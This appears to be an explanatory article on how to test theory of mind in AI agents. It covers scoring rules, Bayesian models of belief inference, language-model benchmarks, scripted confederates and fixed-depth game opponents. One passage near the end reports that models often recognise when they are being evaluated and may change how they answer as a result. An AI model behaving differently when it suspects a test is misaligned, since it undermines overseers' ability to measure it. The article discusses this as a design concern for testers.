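Suppose Sally bets on urn 1 with probability $p$, and the agent's forecast is $q$. Let $o$ be 1 if she bets on urn 1 and 0 if she doesn't. The *Brier score* is $(q-o)^2$, and lower is better. Its expected value is

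$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from the randomness of Sally's bets, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when $q=p$. A scoring rule is *proper* if the true probability gets the best expected score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score because it is proper when measuring how confident language models are in their own answers.

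The *log score* is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The absolute error, $|q-o|$, isn't proper, although it looks just as sensible. The table gives expected scores for three forecasts when Sally bets on urn 1 with probability 0.845.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error | Squared error against the known 0.845 |
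|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.131 | 0.432 | 0.262 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.155 | infinite | 0.155 | 0.024 |

When a test scores forecasts by absolute error, an agent does best by claiming to be certain, even if it is unsure. The Brier score penalises this only mildly. The log score penalises it without limit, because Sally will eventually bet on urn 2 when the agent has given that bet a probability of 0. Testers who use the log score therefore usually keep forecasts just above 0 and just below 1.

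The tester can compute the last column only because Sally is a confederate. The tester knows the probability behind her bets, and so can average the squared distance between the forecasts and that probability (the mean squared error) without waiting to see what she does. This saves many trials, because with Brier scores it takes nearly 90 bets before the expected gap between forecasting 0.845 and forecasting 1 reaches two standard errors.

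An agent's score has to be compared with what it could get without working out what Sally believes. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever she does. A second baseline forecasts that she will bet on urn 1 as often as she has in the past. If she sees two red balls in every round, this forecast soon settles near 0.845 and does as well as an agent that works out her belief. The tester therefore has to vary what she sees. If she sees two reds in half of the rounds and two blues in the other half, her past frequency is 0.5 and the second baseline scores about 0.25, while the correct forecasts still score 0.131.

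Choosing the draws is better than leaving them to chance. Random draws would produce one ball of each colour in 42 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds the correct forecast is 0.5, the same as the constant baseline. Both baselines also apply when a language model forecasts the moves of a k-ToM opponent.

### Working back from a path to a belief

In the urn task, the agent knows what Sally saw. In everyday life, people usually have to infer someone's beliefs from their actions, while also guessing what they want. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of how people do this, called Bayesian theory of mind.

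In one scene, a hungry student is on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks may park. From his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food most and believed that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so an onlooker who assumes that he wants whatever he walks towards would not reach this answer.

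The model starts with a planner, a program that works out what a rational agent would do given its beliefs and desires. Beliefs are probabilities for what is in the far spot, and desires are numbers for how much the student would enjoy each truck. Every step he takes has a small cost. The model then runs this reasoning backwards, from the action to the mental states that would have produced it. For a single action $A$, it calculates

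$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\propto \Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

Here $S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the student perceives, $D$ is his desires, and $B$ is his beliefs before ($B_0$) and after ($B_1$) looking. From right to left, the terms are the onlooker's prior, the probability that the student perceives $P$ in that situation, the probability that this changes his belief from $B_0$ to $B_1$, and the probability that he then takes the action. The action probability uses the softmax rule, so the model allows for some mistakes.

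The model infers belief and desire jointly because each limits what the other can be. When the student walks past the Korean truck, he probably doesn't want Korean food most. He also probably isn't sure that the far spot is empty, because if he were, he would have no reason to walk there, however much he wanted Mexican food. When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, an onlooker learns that he had hoped for a different truck.

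Baker and colleagues compared the model with the average ratings of 16 people on 73 scenes. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlation for beliefs was only −0.02 in a version in which the student already knew where the trucks were, and 0.10 in one in which walking took no effort.

A fourth model represented no mental states and used ten fitted weights to turn the student's movements directly into ratings. It predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62). The belief ratings alone therefore don't show that people reason from a model of how minds cause actions. A second experiment gives better evidence. People watched someone search for food carts and inferred where the hidden carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement-based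 model.

Correlation is also a lenient measure. A model that outputs 0.55 whenever people answer 0.9, and 0.45 whenever they answer 0.1, correlates perfectly with them. Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the movement-based model, whose belief predictions covered a narrower range than people's and mostly fell into two clusters. Squared error would penalise these compressed predictions. There is also a limit to how far the result generalises. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* notes that the Bayesian model has succeeded at least in constrained settings, where an agent can have only a few possible beliefs and desires.

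Researchers have since used the same idea to train language models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, have a model watch someone's actions and list several hypotheses about their mental state, such as the goal they are pursuing, with a probability $q_i$ for each. The model's reward is

$$\sum_i q_i \log\big(P(\text{actions}\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big)-\sum_i q_i\log q_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the $i$-th hypothesis. With only the first sum, the model would do best by putting all of its probability on the single best hypothesis, just as absolute error rewards claims of certainty. With the second sum included, the reward is highest when the probabilities are the ones that Bayes' rule gives for the listed hypotheses. The training needs no labels saying what the person really had in mind.

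### Tests on language models

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models…*, gave the food-truck scenes to language models that can read images. They also tested their own system, LIRAS, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the pictures and instructions into a formal description and a separate program does the Bayesian inference. The table shows correlations with people's average ratings.

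| System | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The first two models' ratings of belief showed essentially no relationship to people's ratings. The models had to read a map from an image as well as reason about the student, and the researchers found many factual errors in both models' written reasoning. o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did much better.

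People seldom state beliefs as numbers, so Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, asked participants to rate sentences instead. Participants watched a player search a maze for keys hidden in boxes, then rated statements such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key." Their model, LaBToM, treats words like "might" and "certain" as thresholds on the player's degree of belief. The thresholds, fitted to participants' ratings, were 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "certain". By these thresholds, Sally thinks urn 1 is likely after one red ball, believes it after two and is certain after four.

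LaBToM's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and, at best, 0.52 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o reached 0.52 with instructions that included a description of the scene and people's ratings of the four other statements about it. It often gave 0.8 or more to statements that people found quite unlikely, and it did worse on the player's initial beliefs (0.41) than on current ones (0.59). LaBToM also distinguished the player's uncertainty from the onlooker's, giving high ratings to claims that the player was unsure when the player's behaviour supported them.

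Sicilia and Alikhani used real conversations, including negotiations over camping supplies and video calls between strangers. Eight language models estimated how sure one speaker was of something, such as liking the other (a first-order task), or how sure one speaker was that the other liked them (second-order). On the first-order task, the models' raw estimates were off by 45 percentage points on average, much worse than always giving the average answer. After the researchers rescaled the estimates using some of the real answers, the error fell to 22 points, but even the best result explained only 7.5 per cent of the variation between speakers.

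These low scores are hard to interpret because the speakers were not confederates whose beliefs had been fixed, and the researchers had to convert ratings on five- and seven-point scales into probabilities. The transcript of a friendly chat may also contain little evidence of how much two people liked each other, and Sicilia and Alikhani note that the task is difficult for people too. They also define a graded version of false belief, called *false uncertainty*, as someone's degree of belief minus the actual probability. Measured against all four draws, Sally's false uncertainty is 0.845 − 0.5, or about 0.345.

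All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so models available at the end of 2026 might score higher.

### Poor arithmetic or poor attribution?

A language model that wrongly puts Sally's belief at 0.75 may have misunderstood what she saw, or it may have understood and miscalculated. In an additional experiment with LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its formal description of each food-truck scene as before, but then had to answer the questions itself instead of passing the description to the Bayesian program. The belief correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.03. The model evidently failed at the inference, which requires working out what a person with a given belief would do as well as doing the arithmetic.

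Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, separated estimating likelihoods from applying Bayes' rule. In their version of the food-truck task, a person moves between rooms towards one of three restaurants, without knowing at first whether all of them are open, and a language model has to infer which food the person prefers. The model first estimates how likely each move would be under each possible preference. Then either a program applies Bayes' rule to these estimates, or the model gets them in a table and does the calculation itself.

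The results from all seven models correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer when the program did the calculation, but only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B achieved this when the models did it themselves. For GPT-4o, the two methods worked equally well. When GPT-4o was given only the scene and the list of preferences, its answers did not correlate significantly with the ideal ones, even with an instruction to think step by step. They did when a single prompt spelled out the steps. So arithmetic limited some of the weaker models, while GPT-4o could do the arithmetic but didn't reliably set up the right calculation.

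A tester can check for this in the urn task by asking the agent for its own posterior on the same evidence. The question has to be asked in a separate conversation, so that the agent can't copy its answer from one question to the other. In that conversation, the agent sees only two red draws and says how likely urn 1 is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) contains a suitable prompt, written for a different task. The prompt gives a model the prior, the exact likelihoods and the results so far, and asks for probabilities that sum to 1.

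| Agent's own belief after two reds | Its answer for Sally | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.845 | No error |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Poor arithmetic, but Sally gets the belief the agent would have in her place |
| 0.845 | 0.5 | Good arithmetic, but Sally gets the agent's current belief |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Poor arithmetic and possibly poor attribution |

The tester can then score the answer for Sally twice, against Bayes' rule and against the agent's own posterior. An agent that answers 0.75 to both questions has a squared error of about 0.009 against Bayes' rule and zero against its own posterior. The tester needs to ask each question more than once, because a language model may give a different number each time.

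This control also detects general overconfidence. In *CogBattery* (2026), 54 language models were on average 86 per cent confident in their answers to a set of questions and got 66 per cent right, while people were 79 per cent confident and got 72 per cent right. An agent that exaggerates its own confidence may exaggerate Sally's by the same amount, and that error would not be evidence of how well it attributes beliefs.

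The control assumes that it makes sense to speak of the agent's own belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide some support for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where they found that an inferred belief predicts the outputs of highly capable models well enough to be a useful description.

Unless a story gives known odds, such as those of drawing a ball from an urn, nobody can say exactly how far evidence like muddy footprints should raise Sally's confidence that somebody has come in. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether language models update their beliefs rationally, instead asks the model for its prior, the likelihood of the evidence and its posterior, then checks whether the three are consistent under Bayes' rule. A tester could ask an agent for the same three numbers for Sally. However, an agent that used its own prior instead of the one the story gives Sally could pass this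 check and still be wrong about what she believes.

Even an agent with good arithmetic may answer 0.5 for Sally because of a difficulty that isn't specific to minds. In the control it sees only two draws, but in the test it sees four and must ignore the last two. To check for this difficulty, the tester can show it all four draws and ask what it would have believed after the first two. If it says 0.845 and still says 0.5 for Sally, it can ignore the blue draws but doesn't do so when the question is about her.

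## How are confederates scripted and kept under control?

In the urn test, Sally's belief comes to 0.845 only because the tester has decided what she sees, what she believed beforehand and how she updates. With a confederate that walks around a room and talks, the tester also has to control what it wants, how it acts on its beliefs, what it says and when it moves.

In the marble test, the tester can't mark an answer right or wrong without knowing what Sally saw and what she wants. The tester must also control where she looks by default, what she says and when she moves. If she never saw the marble, a prediction about where she will look can't be marked unless the tester has set a default. If she says "I left it in the basket" on her way in, or sets off before the tested agent has chosen, the agent can get the answer from her words or her direction without working out what she believes.

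### A team of partners nobody controlled

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with no confederates. Three copies of a language model, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, searched five rooms for five bombs and defused them by cutting coloured wires in the right order. Each had cutters for only two of the three colours, so they needed one another's help. Each agent could see the contents of its own room and the locations of its teammates, and could send both of them a message every round.

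After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether it knew what was in the room (introspection), whether Charlie knew (first-order), and whether Charlie knew that Alpha knew (second-order). No script fixed Charlie's beliefs, so the researchers hired annotators to judge them from the complete record of the game. The annotators considered whether Charlie had seen the event, had visited the room before, or had heard about the event in a message.

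Messages caused the most trouble. In one game, Alpha announced that it was going to Room 8, which it could not reach from where it was. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. The question had a false premise, because Alpha didn't know. Charlie might have believed the announcement, or might have noticed from Alpha's location that the move had failed. The annotators' reference answer gives both possibilities and favours the second, but changes the room to Room 5 partway through. Li and colleagues accept that such answers are "at best an approximation", because they rest on the assumption that a language model processes information as a rational person would.

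| Correct answers (2023 models) | ChatGPT team | GPT-4 team | GPT-4 team with written beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

These percentages are hard to compare, even with each other, because the questions depended on what the agents had just done. Teams that played differently were asked different questions. GPT-4 may have scored slightly higher at second order than at first only because its second-order questions were easier.

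Each agent in the last column's team kept a written summary of its beliefs and updated it every round. Li and colleagues suggest using these summaries as the answer key in future. That would remove the annotators' guesswork, but an agent may not act on the beliefs it writes down.

### Six kinds of confederate

The most obedient confederates are in NCP-ExploreToM, which Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The tested model receives a goal, such as getting Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room, and must achieve it by moving characters and objects between rooms. The characters always go where the model sends them, and otherwise only watch. The tasks build on a program that updates each character's beliefs after every event, so the tester can look up whether the model has succeeded. But the characters draw no conclusions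 from being moved, whereas a person who was repeatedly sent out of a room would soon wonder why.

Some confederates follow rules to pursue their own goals. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues introduced Standoff, a grid-world contest for food, in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*. Its confederates, called "puppets", remember where they last saw each piece of food and head for the best one. The tester can predictably change a puppet's behaviour by changing what it sees.

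An optimal planner computes the best way to reach its goal. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) used planners as one of several "species" of confederate for testing ToMnet, a neural network that watches agents in a grid world and predicts what they will do. The simplest species moved at random, each member with its own fixed probabilities for the five possible moves. Each planner had its own preferences among four objects, received a small penalty for every step and computed its best route. After watching a planner take one walk in one maze, ToMnet could make sensible predictions about which object that planner would seek in another. But the planners saw the whole maze, so they never had a false belief.

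To test false beliefs, the researchers trained neural networks to play the confederates. One species of network was blind, another saw a five-by-five window but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of these networks and then had to predict the behavior of 120 others it had never observed.

The researchers also built a grid-world Sally-Anne test. An agent sees the blue object it prefers, but first has to walk to a marker. When it arrives, the objects sometimes swap places. If the marker is close by, the agent sees the swap and usually doesn't go back to the old spot. If the marker is far away, the agent misses the swap and still goes back. ToMnet had access to every swap, but it predicted that the agents would act on what they themselves had seen. Its predictions were slightly imprecise about the limits of the agents' vision, so it predicted that distant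 swaps would have some effect.

A trained network behaves more naturally than a puppet, but it can have habits that nobody chose. ToMnet sorted the agents that could see but had no memory into two groups, and the researchers then discovered that one group explored mazes by following the right-hand wall and the other by following the left. It is also not known exactly what such a network believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their agents to report where they thought each object was, but these reports don't drive the agents' moves, because the report and the move are separate outputs of the same internal state.

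*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by writing the beliefs into a simulator. Its simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, in six categories such as getting food or attending class. Every place is open, but each pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. The simulator chooses a category from the pedestrian's preferences, then a place in it that the pedestrian believes is open, then a route close to the shortest. The researchers trained a network on 15 pedestrians with eight sets of beliefs, and tested it on new pedestrians with two unfamiliar sets. Given a whole walk, the network identified the right destination 55.9 per cent of the time.

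Because the simulator stores the true beliefs, the researchers could also score the network's belief estimates, which were much weaker. On validation data, the network's F1 score for identifying places that a pedestrian believed closed was 33.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of its "closed" labels that were right with the share of believed-closed places it found. A version with no belief component predicted destinations about as well on the ordinary tests. The destination predictions alone would not have revealed that the belief estimates were poor.

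An instructed language model can hold a conversation, which none of these simulated agents can. The tester might tell the model that it is Sally, who left a marble in the basket and wants it back. But instructions don't control a model as reliably as code controls a scripted agent. Li and colleagues' agents had the rules of the bomb game in their prompts, and 28 per cent of GPT-4's outputs were still not valid actions. Some were attempts to move between unconnected rooms or use cutters the agent didn't have. Newer models probably do better, though a tester shouldn't assume that they never make such mistakes.

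Human actors are the most realistic confederates and the hardest to hold constant. Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr used one in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003). The actor, called the director, told a participant which objects to move around a grid of shelves. Beforehand, the participant had hidden one object in a bag and knew that the director didn't know what it was. If the bag contained a roll of sticky tape and a cassette tape was in plain view, the director could only mean the cassette when she said "move the tape". Participants often took such instructions to refer to the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. This happened even when they believed the director was wrong about what was in the bag.

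Moving the bag is an error only because the director kept to her script. If she could have peeked into the bag, or had chosen her own words, the participant might have been right to move it. She also has to avoid glancing at the cassette, because that would reveal the answer.

| Confederate | Repeatability | Realism | Does the tester know its belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive scripted character | Exact | Low | Yes, from the record of events |
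| Rule follower | Exact | Low, but it reacts to what it sees | Yes, from its stored memory |
| Optimal planner | Exact if the random choices are fixed | Moderate; it has goals but makes no careless mistakes | Yes, if the tester sets it |
| Trained and frozen network | Exact if the random choices are fixed | Moderate; it has habits and makes mistakes | Only what it saw for certain |
| Instructed language model | Wording and actions can vary | High in conversation | Only if it keeps to its role |
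| Human actor | Varies with the actor and the day | Highest | Only if the actor keeps to the script |

The last two kinds are worth the extra effort when the test is partly meant to measure conversation. A rule follower is usually enough for a test about who saw a ball move. Some games also need opponents that reason about the tested agent in turn, and researchers build these as algorithms with a fixed depth of reasoning.

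### Competitive feeding with chimpanzees

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello developed competitive feeding to find out whether chimpanzees know what others have seen. The subject is a subordinate chimpanzee, and the confederate is a dominant one that the subordinate will not usually challenge for food. The experimenters can't script the confederate's behavior, so they control what it sees and rely on its appetite and rank to determine what it does.

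In the version that Michelson and colleagues describe in their 2021 review, a trial runs as follows.

1. The two animals wait in cages on opposite sides of an enclosure that contains two barriers.
2. An experimenter puts food on the subordinate's side of one barrier. The dominant's door is either open or closed during this "baiting".
3. In some trials, the experimenter then moves the food to the other barrier, again with the dominant's door open or closed.
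4. The subordinate comes out first. The dominant's door opens only when the subordinate touches the floor of the enclosure, or after thirty seconds.

The head start makes the subordinate choose before it can see where the dominant is going. To stop the subordinate from learning that it always wins the race, the experimenters mix in trials where the food lies in the open and both animals come out together.

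| Condition | What the dominant saw | Where it should expect food | What the subordinate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing | Nowhere in particular | Take the food |
| Informed control | The baiting | At the food | Leave it |
| Misinformed | The baiting, but not the move | At the first barrier | Take the food from the second |
| Misinformed control | The baiting and the move | At the second barrier | Leave it |

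The misinformed condition is a nonverbal false-belief task. Its control has the same two food placements and differs only in whether the dominant could watch the second one. In another experiment, two dominants wait opposite the subject, and only one has seen the baiting. Before choosing, the subject learns which dominant will come out.

In a 2000 experiment, subordinates got more food when the dominant could not see one of the pieces. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli objected in 2007 that rules about behaviour might explain such results, and proposed a stricter design with several buckets and two pieces of food. The subject first learns to take the larger piece when alone. It then learns to settle for the smaller piece when facing a dominant that always takes the larger one. After this training, it faces at least eight situations in which the dominant may have missed some of what happened.

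### Competitive feeding in grid worlds

Standoff turns this design into a game. Two treats go into boxes, and the puppet starts slightly closer to the boxes than the tested agent, so it wins if they both choose the same box. An opaque block can cover the puppet's view at any moment. When the puppet and agent are released, curtains hide them from each other while they decide.

In one trial, the puppet and the tested agent both see a small treat go into a box. A block then comes down and obstructs the puppet's view while a large treat goes into another box. The puppet knows only about the small treat and goes for that, so the tested agent should take the large one.

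In a game with five boxes, the large treat must be worth more than five times as much as the small one. Otherwise, an agent might do best by always taking the small one, whatever the puppet believes. A small penalty for opening an empty box discourages guessing.

In *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024), the opponent could have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about where each treat was, which makes nine combinations. The researchers tested each combination with the opponent present and with it absent. They varied which placements and swaps the opponent saw, and the order of those moves, to produce 296 sequences of events and 47,040 trials.

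This variety catches agents that have learned "if the opponent missed the large treat, take it". Suppose the large treat is put in box A while the opponent can't see, and the small one in box B while it can. The treats are then swapped while the opponent can't see. The opponent believes there is only one small treat, in box B, so it goes there and gets the large treat by accident. The tested agent should therefore go to box A for the small one.

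The researchers trained a small neural network with a memory to choose the best box after being shown each sequence. It was at least 97 per cent accurate on the kinds of trial it had trained on. They also trained networks on a single combination of beliefs, or on trials without an opponent plus one combination with an opponent, and tested them on the rest. These networks did well on new combinations when the same choices happened to be correct, and poorly otherwise. Unlike the chimpanzees, the networks did not have to walk to the box they chose.

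Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, tested what the task requires by splitting it into modules that work out what the agent saw, what the opponent saw, what each believes and what each will choose. When every module followed hand-written rules, the system got every trial right. They then replaced one module at a time with random output. When the module for what the opponent saw was random, the system still got every trial right when the agent was alone, but did very badly when the opponent had a false belief. In this system, at least, a high score on false-belief trials depends on tracking what the opponent saw.

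They also tried having the agent use the same learned modules for itself and for the opponent, on the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. The agent still could not handle new situations reliably.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version with one piece of food and a dominant agent that doesn't learn. The tested agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. The dominant and the food start at random places in a five-by-five area, which gives more than 20,000 starting arrangements. After 20 million training steps, the best agent took unseen food 93.4 per cent of the time and left seen food alone 99.3 per cent of the time.

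The score depends entirely on the dominant's line of sight, so the task tests whether an agent can tell what another sees. It doesn't involve false beliefs. Labash and colleagues credit their agents with only "level 0" perspective taking, meaning the right behaviour after extensive practice, because chimpanzees pass without any training on the task.

They also found, unexpectedly, that the best way to present the world to an agent depended on the task. Networks that saw the grid as a map learned more quickly to judge whether the dominant could see the food. But when agents had to walk to the food, they did best if they saw and moved relative to their own position. An agent can evidently fail this test because it has trouble steering, even if its view makes it easier to work out what the dominant sees.

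### Checking that the confederate did its job

Software bugs or an actor's forgotten lines can make a confederate depart from its script, so a careful tester checks the confederate before scoring the agent under test. For a confederate that follows fixed rules, the simplest check is to replay the log. A separate program goes through the events, keeps only those the confederate could see, and works out what it should believe and do. If the confederate last saw a treat in box 2 but went to box 4, the trial is faulty.

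Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a similar check on their trained networks. They measured how much a swap changed the agent's own probabilities of moving in each direction, comparing the same moment in the same maze with and without the swap. For agents with a five-by-five view, swaps within two squares often changed these probabilities, but swaps out of sight did not. The researchers therefore knew how the confederates responded before they compared ToMnet's predictions with those responses.

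The confederate's position and identity should vary too. In the knower-guesser task, which the 2021 review by Michelson and colleagues also covers, one experimenter hides food while another is out of the room, and both then point to where they think it is. If the same person always hides the food, an animal can learn to trust that person without considering what either experimenter saw. Likewise, if the well-informed puppet is always red, the subject can learn to trust red puppets.

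A confederate's movements can also reveal its belief. If Sally hesitates only when she is mistaken, the tested agent can respond to the hesitation. In the grid-world Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore forced the agents along a hand-drawn route, so that they moved identically up to the point where a swap did or did not occur.

Even so, the agents walked further when the swap was to be out of sight, so an observer could have learned that distant swaps don't matter without considering sight. But the researchers also used agents with different ranges of vision, so a swap at a given distance was visible to some and invisible to others. ToMnet's predictions differed between these agents in the right direction, although it had to infer each agent's range from its past behaviour.

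A language model instructed to play Sally needs further checks. The tester can run it alone through every condition beforehand and count how often it does what Sally should do. Its prompt should contain only what Sally knows. If the prompt also describes Anne moving the marble, the model has to respond without using that information, and it may reveal the new location. It is safer to have a program decide where Sally goes and use the model only to word her lines.

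Even occasional lapses by a confederate affect the scores. If the model playing Sally goes to the marble's real location in one false-belief trial out of ten, a tested agent that always predicts from her false belief will score 90 per cent, and one that ignores beliefs will score 10 per cent instead of zero. The tester can discard the faulty trials, but must identify them from the log, not from the tested agent's answers.

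Confederates are harder to control when they and the tested agent can talk to each other. If the agent tells Sally "your marble is in the box" and she goes to the box, she is still in role because she is acting on what she was told. The answer key has to change to match her new belief.

### What the tested agent knows, and what it suspects

The tested agent also needs some information about the confederate. Li and colleagues told each agent that its teammates could see only as much as it could and would not know what it had done unless it told them. Animals and reinforcement-learning agents can't read such a briefing, so they have to learn from experience that the competitor wants the food and can't see through a closed door. Keysar's participants hid the object in the bag themselves, so they could be sure who knew what it was.

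A tester has to decide how much to tell the agent about the confederate's behavior. An agent that knows too little may fail for lack of information. In Standoff, an opponent that has seen neither treat picks a fixed box, and the agent can't work out which one from the opponent's beliefs. Michelson and colleagues therefore made a separate set of trials that can teach the agent how an uninformed opponent behaves. But a tester who states the full rule ("the opponent goes to the last place where it saw the large treat") gives the agent a formula to apply.

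The agent's beliefs about what the confederate is can also matter. Devaine and colleagues' volunteers did better against the same kind of algorithm when they thought they were playing people. A language model that believes it faces a script may likewise treat it as a mechanism, and this could be reasonable.

Language models can often tell that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both were better at this when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat. Later models may well be better. However, the researchers asked the models directly,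 and a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted.

Suspecting a test could raise or lower a model's score. A model that recognises a Sally-Anne story may answer "the basket" because that is how such stories end. One that has to give a character a false belief may suspect that its honesty is being tested and hold back, which would look like a failure to understand beliefs. A model might also consider more carefully what its partner knows in an obvious test than it would in ordinary work.

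Testers can partly address the first of these problems by including stories that look like false-belief tasks but aren't. For instance, Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, then tells her about it at the door. A model that has only recognised the genre will still say "the basket", which is wrong. Hesitation about deceiving a character is harder to detect, but the tester can give the model the same goal of creating a false belief for an innocent purpose, such as a surprise party, and see whether it succeeds more often.

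## How is an opponent built to reason at a fixed order?

The puppets in Standoff go where they last saw food, regardless of how the tested agent has played. In a repeated game, the confederate can also learn from the agent's past moves or work out what the agent expects it to do next, and the experimenter can fix how many steps of this reasoning the confederate takes. The agent only has to win and doesn't have to answer questions about beliefs.

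The best-developed confederates of this kind are *k-ToM opponents*, game-playing algorithms that learn by Bayesian updating and model their opponent at recursion level k. 0-ToM tracks only the other player's past moves, and each higher level models its opponent as a lower-level player. A player who reasons one step deeper than a k-ToM opponent can predict and exploit its moves, while a player who reasons less deeply than the opponent gets exploited.

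### Hide-and-seek with two hiding places

In the standard game, the confederate hides something on the left or the right, and the tested agent chooses where to look. The first number in each cell is the seeker's points and the second is the hider's.

| | Hider chooses left | Hider chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker looks left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Seeker looks right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A seeker who chooses where to look by tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average against any hider. To win more, she has to predict where the hider will go.

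**0-ToM.** This hider treats the seeker as a coin whose bias may slowly drift. Let $a_t$ be 1 if she looks left in round $t$ and 0 if she looks right, and let $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds into a probability. 0-ToM keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the log-odds that she looks left, and a variance $\Sigma$ that measures its uncertainty. After each round it updates both:

$$\Sigma_t \approx \left[\frac{1}{\Sigma_{t-1}+\sigma}+s(\mu_{t-1})\big(1-s(\mu_{t-1})\big)\right]^{-1}$$

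$$\mu_t \approx \mu_{t-1}+\Sigma_t\big(a_t-s(\mu_{t-1})\big)$$

The last bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what she did and what 0-ToM expected. $\Sigma_t$ determines how far the estimate moves in response. The volatility $\sigma$ is how quickly 0-ToM assumes her habits can change. It stops $\Sigma$ from shrinking to zero, so recent rounds always count for more than old ones.

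The predicted probability that she looks left next is roughly $p=s(\mu/\sqrt{1+0.36\,\Sigma})$, which is closer to one half when 0-ToM is less certain. With typical settings ($\mu=0$, $\Sigma=1$ and $\sigma=0.135$ at the start), $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.71 as she looks left three times in a row. If she then looks right once, $p$ drops back to 0.60.

Hiding on the left earns $1-p$ on average and hiding on the right earns $p$, so the advantage of the left is $1-2p$. 0-ToM then chooses by the softmax rule:

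$$P(\text{hide left})=s\!\left(\frac{1-2p}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Its inverse has the same role as $\beta$ in the urn test. When $p$ is 0.71, 0-ToM hides on the left 11 per cent of the time if $\tau$ is 0.2, and 40 per cent if $\tau$ is 1.

The **1-ToM** hider assumes the seeker is a 0-ToM player, who tracks where things have been hidden and looks where she expects the next one. If 1-ToM knew her volatility and temperature, it could run the 0-ToM update on its *own* past hiding places to get $q$, the probability she assigns to the next object being on the left. She would then look left with probability $s((2q-1)/\tau_{\text{seeker}})$.

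But 1-ToM doesn't know these two parameters, so it has to infer them from her moves. Call the pair $\theta$, and write $v(\theta)$ for the value of $(2q-1)/\tau_{\text{seeker}}$ that they imply. 1-ToM's estimate of $\theta$ then changes by

$$\hat\theta_t \approx \hat\theta_{t-1}+\Sigma_t W_{t-1}\big(a_t-s(v(\hat\theta_{t-1}))\big),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is now the uncertainty about $\theta$, and $W$ is the gradient of $v$, or how much $v$ would change if each parameter changed slightly. This is again a prediction error multiplied by a learning rate. The difference is that 0-ToM learns what she does, while 1-ToM learns how she learns.

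**2-ToM.** This hider doesn't know whether the seeker is 0-ToM or 1-ToM, so it runs a model of each and keeps a probability $\pi_\kappa$ for each level $\kappa$. After every move it applies Bayes' rule:

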